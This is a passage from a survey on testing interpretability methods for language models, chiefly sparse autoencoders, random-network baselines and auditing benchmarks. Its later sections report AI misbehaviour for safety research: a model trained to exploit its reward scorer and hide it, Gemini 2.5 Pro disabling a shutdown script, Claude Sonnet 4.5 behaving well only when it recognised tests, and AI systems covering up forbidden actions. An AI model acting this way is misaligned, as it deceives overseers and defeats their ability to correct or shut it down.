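Many of the features that researchers scored with language models came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is meant to undo superposition by separating the overlapping directions. The first papers supported this idea with high interpretability scores and striking demonstrations. From 2025, other researchers replaced the weights of the language model being studied, or parts of the SAE, with random numbers, and several of the scores hardly fell.

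### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The SAE's encoder turns x into one number per feature, and its decoder uses those numbers to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts the weights W, the biases b and c, and the directions, which all have length 1, to reduce

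L = average of [‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)]

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, or by setting only the third feature to 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours using only the third feature. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each token.

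The loss has no term for meaning or for what the model does with x afterwards, so researchers need separate evidence that a feature means something and that the model uses it.

### The evidence in the early papers

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main SAE learned 4,096 features. They trusted no metric more than human judgment, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, blindly scored a mixture of features and neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation, which guards against labelling a neuron from its top examples alone.

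Anthropic's Claude also predicted feature activations better than neuron activations. In another test, Claude read a description and judged which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The causal evidence was stronger. One feature fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched its label. SAE training uses only the activations, not their effects on the output, so training alone could not have produced this agreement between the features' labels and their effects. But the researchers had chosen these features for detailed study because they were easy to analyse.

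They also measured how well the whole set of features could stand in for the layer:

loss recovered = 1 − (extra loss with the SAE's version of x)/(extra loss with x set to zero)

The main SAE recovered 79%. The researchers consider this an overestimate because the baseline, a model with its only MLP layer set to zero, is very weak. In parallel work, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also found SAE features more interpretable than neurons.

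*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with SAEs of up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal activation, a technique called steering, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The bridge demonstration set a feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, which a model never reaches by itself. Steering at that strength shows that a direction can push the output towards a topic, but it provides much less evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use. The tests of a "code error" feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are more informative. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it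 also fired on division by zero. When the researchers increased its activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set the activation to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features scored higher on average. They acknowledged that they could check whether a concept was present when its feature fired, but had trouble measuring whether the feature fired whenever the concept was present. They also acknowledged that their largest SAE was incomplete. They found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

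### Features from random transformers

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random baseline. They shuffled the entries in each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. They had therefore applied the main lesson of the saliency-map tests in Anthropic's first detailed SAE paper, although they judged the random features by looking at them.

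Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison with scores and larger models. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. One was the model before training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random values of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

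In another version, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The word "dog" then had a different vector at each occurrence, so no feature could consistently respond to it. This version shows what scores to expect when there is nothing consistent to find.

A language model wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. It then scored them, mainly by fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The version with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. In the smallest models, however, random weights lowered the scores, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

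The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

| Version of the model | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Entropy of the features |
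|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Close to the trained model | Usually low, with no similar rise |
| Trained weights, inconsistent tokens | Close to guessing | High throughout |

The trained model's features therefore become less tied to single words in later layers, while those of the random models mostly do not. But entropy was also high where the features meant nothing, so it cannot replace the interpretability score and is useful only together with evidence that a feature has a consistent meaning.

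### What a random network preserves

A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text. Suppose that each input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set. If D holds the directions and z says which ones are active, then x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix R gives

Rx = (RD)z

Multiplying x by R changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE trained on Rx can still find directions that turn on and off with the words in the text. "Fires on the word 'dog'" may therefore be a true description of a feature in a random network.

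Heap and colleagues also passed random inputs without such structure through a small random network, and an SAE could reconstruct the outputs from surprisingly few features. Random layers may therefore create some apparent structure as well as preserve structure already in their inputs. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

The problem may be worse for language than for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess transformers, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In text, a rare concept often has its own rare word, which is already separate at the input. In chess, no single part of the input marks a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, so a network must compute it from the positions of several pieces.

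The paper's first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title instead identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, but that an average interpretability score does not show whether they do.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

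Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and set them to use 20 at a time, though nobody knows the right numbers for a real model. They counted how many of the true directions had a close match among the SAE's directions and measured the fraction of variance explained.

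When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. One of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each data point, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering few directions because a few common directions account for much of the data, and it can approximate the rest with combinations that match no single true direction.

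This is strong evidence against using reconstruction as proof, since the SAEs failed on data built to suit them. It is weaker evidence of how many features SAEs miss in language models, because the artificial directions occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts, and TopK's advantage did not hold in a real model.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations but fixed some of their parts at random values. They used three baselines:

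- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but their cosine similarity with their random starting points must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide which inputs activate each feature most, and only the activation threshold and the directions can change.

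The summary figures look bad for SAEs. The baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), which tests how well a single feature identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review. On causal editing, they scored slightly higher than the trained SAEs (0.73 against 0.72).

But these figures do not all come from the same baseline. The detailed results for one SAE design, on a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, are more mixed:

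| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but did badly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing but not on probing. Across two models, three layers and two designs, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are really equal.

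An edit that did nothing would score 0.5 on the editing test. In this test, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so such an edit would get 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for doing nothing. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good SAE from a bad one there.

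The soft-frozen decoder is the most serious challenge, since it was never significantly worse than the trained SAE on editing. It is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so a large part of each direction can still be learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of being within 0.8 of any particular true feature, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature that closely.

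They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.681, still above the 0.562 for directions frozen at the same kind of random start. So small learned adjustments account for much of the difference between random directions and a trained SAE. This supports their suggestion that SAEs get most of their performance without moving far from where they started, but it does not show that random directions work just as well.

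Probing scores have a different weakness. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and with so many to choose from, some will match by chance. When the test combined the five best features instead of using only one, the trained SAE beat the best baseline by a wider margin, scoring 0.849 against 0.797.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their results support that conclusion, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

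### Different seeds and simpler methods

Korznikov and colleagues also list problems that other groups had reported. One is from Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. SAEs start from random weights, and changing the random seed that sets those weights leads to a different set of features. If the features were simply the parts of the model, different seeds should produce the same features.

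Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, had trained a second transformer from a different seed and found a close match for their Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activations. Both results can be true. The features they examined in detail, which also included ones for Hebrew and DNA sequences, respond to sharply defined kinds of text, and such features may recur even if many others do not. In the artificial data, the SAEs reliably found only the most common directions, which may be one reason for the difference.

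The number of features an SAE has also affects which ones it finds. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next size up, and eleven in the largest. Whether the model appears to have a single San Francisco feature therefore depends on which SAE a researcher uses.

Other researchers asked whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that they had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines, including asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt, steered models better than SAEs did. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it would give SAE research lower priority.

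These comparisons count against SAEs as tools, but they do not show that the features are false. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact property to be detected, while an SAE has to find its features without labels, so the SAE should not be expected to win most comparisons.

The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't already know which properties to test for. Templeton and colleagues found the code error feature by looking at which features were active on programming text, then worked out how many kinds of error it covered. To train a probe for misspelled variables, someone would have had to think of them first. Once researchers have found a feature with an SAE, though, they can label examples and train a probe for it, so the SAE may offer no further advantage.

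### How far the parallel with saliency maps goes

The experiment by Heap and colleagues has the same basic design as the 2018 randomization test by Adebayo and colleagues, but it compared average scores rather than the explanations themselves. The features behind those scores did change. An SAE that found single words in a random network and broader ideas in a trained one would be responding to the network, even if both sets of features got the same score.

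The two methods also have different purposes. A saliency map is supposed to show why a network made a decision, and a random network has learned no basis for one. But even random activations contain information about the words, and an SAE feature is supposed to show what the activations contain. Yona and Greenfeld had raised a similar objection to the test for saliency maps.

Testing a feature's effects avoids part of this problem, because a random transformer makes no sensible predictions for its features to influence. The ablations by Bricken and colleagues are therefore better evidence than their interpretability scores. But causal tests also need a control, as the frozen baselines show.

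Those baselines randomize the tool and leave the language model intact, so they are closer to the control tasks for probes and to the comparison of BERT's neurons with random directions than to the 2018 test. Like those random directions, a frozen encoder can pick out real patterns, because its inputs are the activations of a trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the baseline to match the claim, for example by randomizing only one block of a network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. If a feature also appears when the embeddings are trained but every later layer is random, the later layers did not need to learn it. If it appears only in the fully trained model, it depends on training, but researchers still have to check whether its label is correct and whether the model uses it.

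## Benchmarks with known answers and tests of practical use

A random baseline can reveal that a score is too easy to reach, but not which explanation of a network is right. Some researchers therefore build networks with known mechanisms and check whether an interpretability method finds them. Others measure whether a method helps someone do a practical task, such as discovering what a model's outputs conceal.

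### Planted mechanisms

Tracr, released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The compiled network marks each character with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then gives equal weight to every character so far, which averages the marks:

| Character | x | a | x | x |
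|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Whoever compiles the network knows which components carry out the program, so a proposed circuit is correct if it contains those components and the connections between them. But Miller and colleagues showed with this network that the correct circuit depends on the method of ablation, so researchers still have to define what counts as correct even when they know the program.

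Compiled weights also look nothing like the weights that training produces, so a method might succeed on them but fail on an ordinary model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) started from a Tracr circuit and trained a transformer to respond to interchange interventions as that circuit would. The resulting model has a known circuit, but its weights and activations resemble those of a naturally trained model.

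The resemblance probably has limits. A network trained to follow one clean circuit is unlikely to develop the backup heads that complicated the study of GPT-2, so a method can pass this test even if it can't handle redundancy.

FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, applies the same idea to written descriptions. An AI agent describes a function of the kind that part of a network might compute, and the correct description is already known. If the function doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged, "doubles its input" is wrong for negative numbers, and checking this doesn't require a second language model's opinion of the neuron. However, people chose these functions partly because they could describe them, and a learned neuron may have no short, accurate description.

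### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

When a model has learned by itself, nobody knows the correct explanation of how it works. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared benchmark for such models, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The team included Wiegreffe and Belinkov, from the older research community. The benchmark has four tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

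Researchers develop a method on public examples and submit it for scoring on private ones. In the indirect-object task, the private sentences use names that don't appear in the public ones. The benchmark also specifies the second prompt that supplies the replacement activations, because the choice of that prompt largely defines the task.

One of the benchmark's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. If m is the logit difference between two answers, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated, then a circuit's faithfulness is

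f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(N) − m(∅))

Mueller and colleagues measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method's score doesn't depend on one convenient cut-off. They then calculate two areas as the circuit's share of the connections, k, grows from 0 to 1:

CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

Researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, and each area suits one of them. CPR, for which higher is better, suits someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task. CMD, for which 0 is best, suits someone who wants to reproduce all of the model's behavior, including the effects of parts that make it worse at the task. Suppose f is 0.6 for every circuit with fewer than half the connections and 1.4 for the larger ones. Then CPR is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1, the same as for circuits that always match the model.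 CMD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, because it counts overshooting as an error.

The best method on average was attribution patching with integrated gradients. Attribution patching is the usual shortcut for patching every connection separately, and estimates each effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × ∂m/∂(activation)

Like saliency maps, this estimate fails where the gradient is flat. Averaging the gradient over five steps helps, for the same reason averaging helped Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017. Their method, integrated gradients, is better justified here than it was for photographs, because here it estimates the effect of an experiment that researchers can also run.

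Mueller and colleagues also trained an InterpBench-style model to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit, so the same methods can be compared on a planted mechanism and a learned one for the same task. They score each method on the planted circuit by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

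| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, 1 is best) | GPT-2 small (CMD, 0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs, activations from another prompt | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
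| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Performance on the planted circuit did not reliably predict performance on GPT-2. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. It also measures each connection alone, which can mislead when several matter together. The information flow routes method links components whose outputs and inputs look similar, without any intervention. It matched integrated gradients on the planted circuit but did much worse on GPT-2. On the same task in two other models, it did worse than random scores.

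Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. AUROC compares connections with an answer key, while CMD compares only behaviour. CMD also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, so it favours methods that searched with the same kind of replacement, as Mueller and colleagues expected. One planted model isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributes, but the disagreement shows that a ranking based on planted circuits needs checking before anyone relies on it for real ones.

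The methods did best on tasks researchers already knew well. For Llama 3.1, the best CMD was 0.01 on the indirect-object task and close to zero on arithmetic, but 0.18 on the harder science questions.

### Scoring the location of a variable

The other track starts from a hypothesis about a model's algorithm, and researchers compete to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. In 17 + 25, for example, the ones add up to 12, so the usual method carries a 1 and gives 42. In 30 + 47, nothing is carried. If researchers have found where the model stores the carried digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of many such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

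The track also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark about facts that share an activation. The activation for a city encodes its country, continent and language, and a method has to change one without changing the others. Half the questions are about the attribute that should change and half are about one that should not, so copying the whole activation gets about half of them right, as does changing nothing.

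These are the average results for Llama 3.1 across its layers, in per cent:

| What researchers intervened on | Position of the right answer (science questions) | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 74 | 58 | 54 |
| Single coordinates | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 47 | 47 | 35 |

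Distributed alignment search was the best method overall, as expected, since it alone trains its directions on the answers that the benchmark scores. It is more damaging for SAEs that their features were generally no better than single coordinates when both got the same help in choosing which ones to use. The paper calls these coordinates "neurons", but they are mostly entries of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Cammarata considers interpretable. The result therefore neither supports nor undermines that claim. SAEBench, another benchmark from 2025, does not allow this comparison because it scores SAEs only against other SAEs.

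"Correct" here means only that the model responds as the proposed algorithm does, which is a weaker standard than for a compiled network because the proposal might be wrong. No method clearly found the carried digit. Gemma 2's results were at chance and Llama's were only a little better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the digit might be stored in a form these methods can't detect, or that these models have no such variable. The second explanation is plausible because Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude 3.5 Haiku adding numbers without carrying. If the models don't carry, the benchmark would raise the score of a method that found a carried digit when it should lower it.

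*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports higher scores from a later contest that used both tracks. The most effective entries on the circuit track combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable, which suggests that the instability Méloux and colleagues measured had been reducing accuracy. The largest gains on the variable track came from non-linear maps between activations and variables.

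The gains from non-linear maps are hard to interpret because the benchmark accepts any reversible map, the freedom that Sutter and colleagues had warned about. Private test examples guard against memorized answers, but they don't rule out a map that computes the variable itself. Running each winning entry on a randomized copy of the model would help separate what the model represents from what the map has learned.

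### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective instead of a circuit. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarizes research, describes how the teams' access differed:

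| Access | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SAE features, training data and unrestricted use of the model (two teams) | Found the objective |
| Training data and unrestricted use of the model, but no SAE features | Found the objective |
| Only the ordinary interface that customers use | Failed |

One team succeeded without SAE features. It wrote the beginning of the model's reply as a private note about what the model must remember not to mention, and the model completed the note. An auditor can therefore succeed without SAEs, but the game doesn't show how much SAEs helped the two teams that had them. The team that failed also lacked SAEs, as well as the training data and the ability to write the model's replies.

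Afterwards, the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Searching the training data and examining SAE features worked best, though a keyword search helps only someone who knows which words to look for. Having the model write as another character also looked promising, because the character may have the model's knowledge without its training to withhold it.

One model and four teams are too few to rank tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it (example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it) with two kinds of training to stop the models confessing.

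The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, so the useful comparison is between chat alone and chat with one more tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
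| Another model writes many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The auditor uses these same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model in bulk and don't use its internals. Tools that read or change activations helped in some conditions. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference. SAEs and the logit lens, which reads a prediction from a middle layer, helped very little on any kind of model. Asking a second language model to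 describe the activations worked better and outperformed plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools' output without the agent, and found that tools whose output looked good often failed to help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or collected good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. The low scores therefore partly reflect Claude Haiku 4.5's limits as an auditor, and a stronger model might get more from the same SAE. The results are also evidence against judging a tool by its output alone, as most SAE scores do.

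The way a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. With the best prompting tool, the agent succeeded on 87% of attempts with document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession, and on 83% with those that had the stronger training. On models trained with conversations, the tool's advantage was modest, and it largely disappeared with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple interpretability methods can recover the content of invented training documents. Results that differ between planting methods may not apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

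Later results with other tools have been mixed. Natural language autoencoders helped an auditor find a similar planted objective, but the auditor still failed most of the time. Shone and Dunlap report that ordinary neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They compare each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, so their auditor also needs the earlier model.

CHIVE, a 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies behaviour that nobody planted. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt, and measures across 30 responses whether the behaviour changes. These results serve as the answer key, and agents with tools for reading activations predicted them no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This is a fair test of whether the tools explain which part of the prompt caused the behaviour,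 but an activation could also hold information that no edit to the prompt would reveal.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that practical results would become its main measure of progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works, after being disappointed by its own and others' progress towards one. The obstacles they listed included superposition, the persistent errors of SAEs, and self-repair, which keeps interventions from producing clear results.

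They now start from a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task they can measure today. If the goal is to identify the hidden aims of future AI systems, the proxy task might be to find an objective planted in a current model. They recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

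The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by the usual measures, reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features. They eventually realized that they didn't know what a smaller reconstruction error meant, or how small it needed to be. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

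The team gives two examples of simple methods that worked. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied. This was an intervention with a predicted result, but it changed only the prompt and did not edit activations directly. The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous.

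In the other example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with being tested, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

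### Whether a useful method has to be true

The Sonnet result shows that a method can be useful even if its explanation isn't right. Subtracting the direction may have removed the model's suspicion, which would make 8% a better estimate of how it behaves in real use. Or it may have made the model behave worse for some other reason. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. They also report that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so researchers who stopped after trying one of those would have found the same model more reassuring.

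Yogesh's general objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is that researchers must choose between understanding the machine and "moving the metric". An explanation of a model's activations might improve an auditor's success rate even if it describes thoughts the model never had. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation, had the same fault.

The choice is less stark if the practical task is itself a prediction. Nanda and colleagues count any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided the phenomenon matters to the larger goal. For instance, if one direction causes a model to refuse harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply. They also give more weight to evidence from outside interpretability, such as a change in how often a model blackmails someone, than to a convincing label on an SAE feature. Morcos and Leavitt had asked for something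 similar in 2020. A prediction can still come true for the wrong reason, so a good result on one task doesn't rule out other explanations.

Any fixed task also tempts researchers to optimize the score. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as a note by the model that it should lie now. It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that came without an admission. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review, objects that they don't say who should check for this, when, or how. The SAE work illustrates the problem well, since the team had been optimizing reconstruction for months before deciding that it was the wrong thing to measure.

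A benchmark's private test set stops researchers from fitting a method to particular sentences, but not from fitting it to the scoring formula. Mueller and colleagues also warned that if everyone studies the same tasks, methods may improve only on those, so they included two tasks that earlier circuit researchers had hardly studied.

Practical targets may also discourage discoveries that nobody can plan. In a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps. Lindsey's team works between these positions. According to Nanda and colleagues, it explores without a fixed task, often for weeks, and uses objective tasks mainly to check what it has found. They think this approach suits the team better than it would suit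 most researchers, because the team has early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also still studying the basic science of how models think and generalize.

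Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with the failure of any method. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

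Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about the announcement, reports that Anthropic considers current methods of monitoring activations too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. These methods can already catch some problems that reading a model's text would miss. It is harder to measure how many problems they miss, because nobody has a list of a deployed model's hidden behaviours. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting behaviours in a model and counting how many are found, but in AuditBench the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted.

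## 2024 to 2026: proposals to make the field more rigorous

Many of the tests described so far suit only one kind of explanation. For example, control tasks are used to check probes, and the hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues are used to evaluate circuits. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed rules for the whole field, often borrowing from neuroscience, psychology and medicine.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

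In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and its brain seemed to respond to human emotions. The standard analysis produced this result because it tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised), Méloux and colleagues reproduced the mistake using a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for parts of its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant. Correcting for the number of tests would remove them, but not the harder problem that a probe can read sentiment from a random network better than chance.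 It can do so because random layers still pass on information about the words.

They therefore recommend a computational null, a version of the network that lacks the computation the explanation describes. The basic test has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomize the network's weights and apply the whole method again. Repeat this B times.
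3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T)/(B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks reaches T, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them reaches T, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe:

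| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, from BERT | Better in every layer | No clear difference in any layer |
| Part of speech, from BERT | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160M | Better | Better in the final layers |

For the locations, they kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so they already contained much of the apparent map of the world before the first layer processed them.

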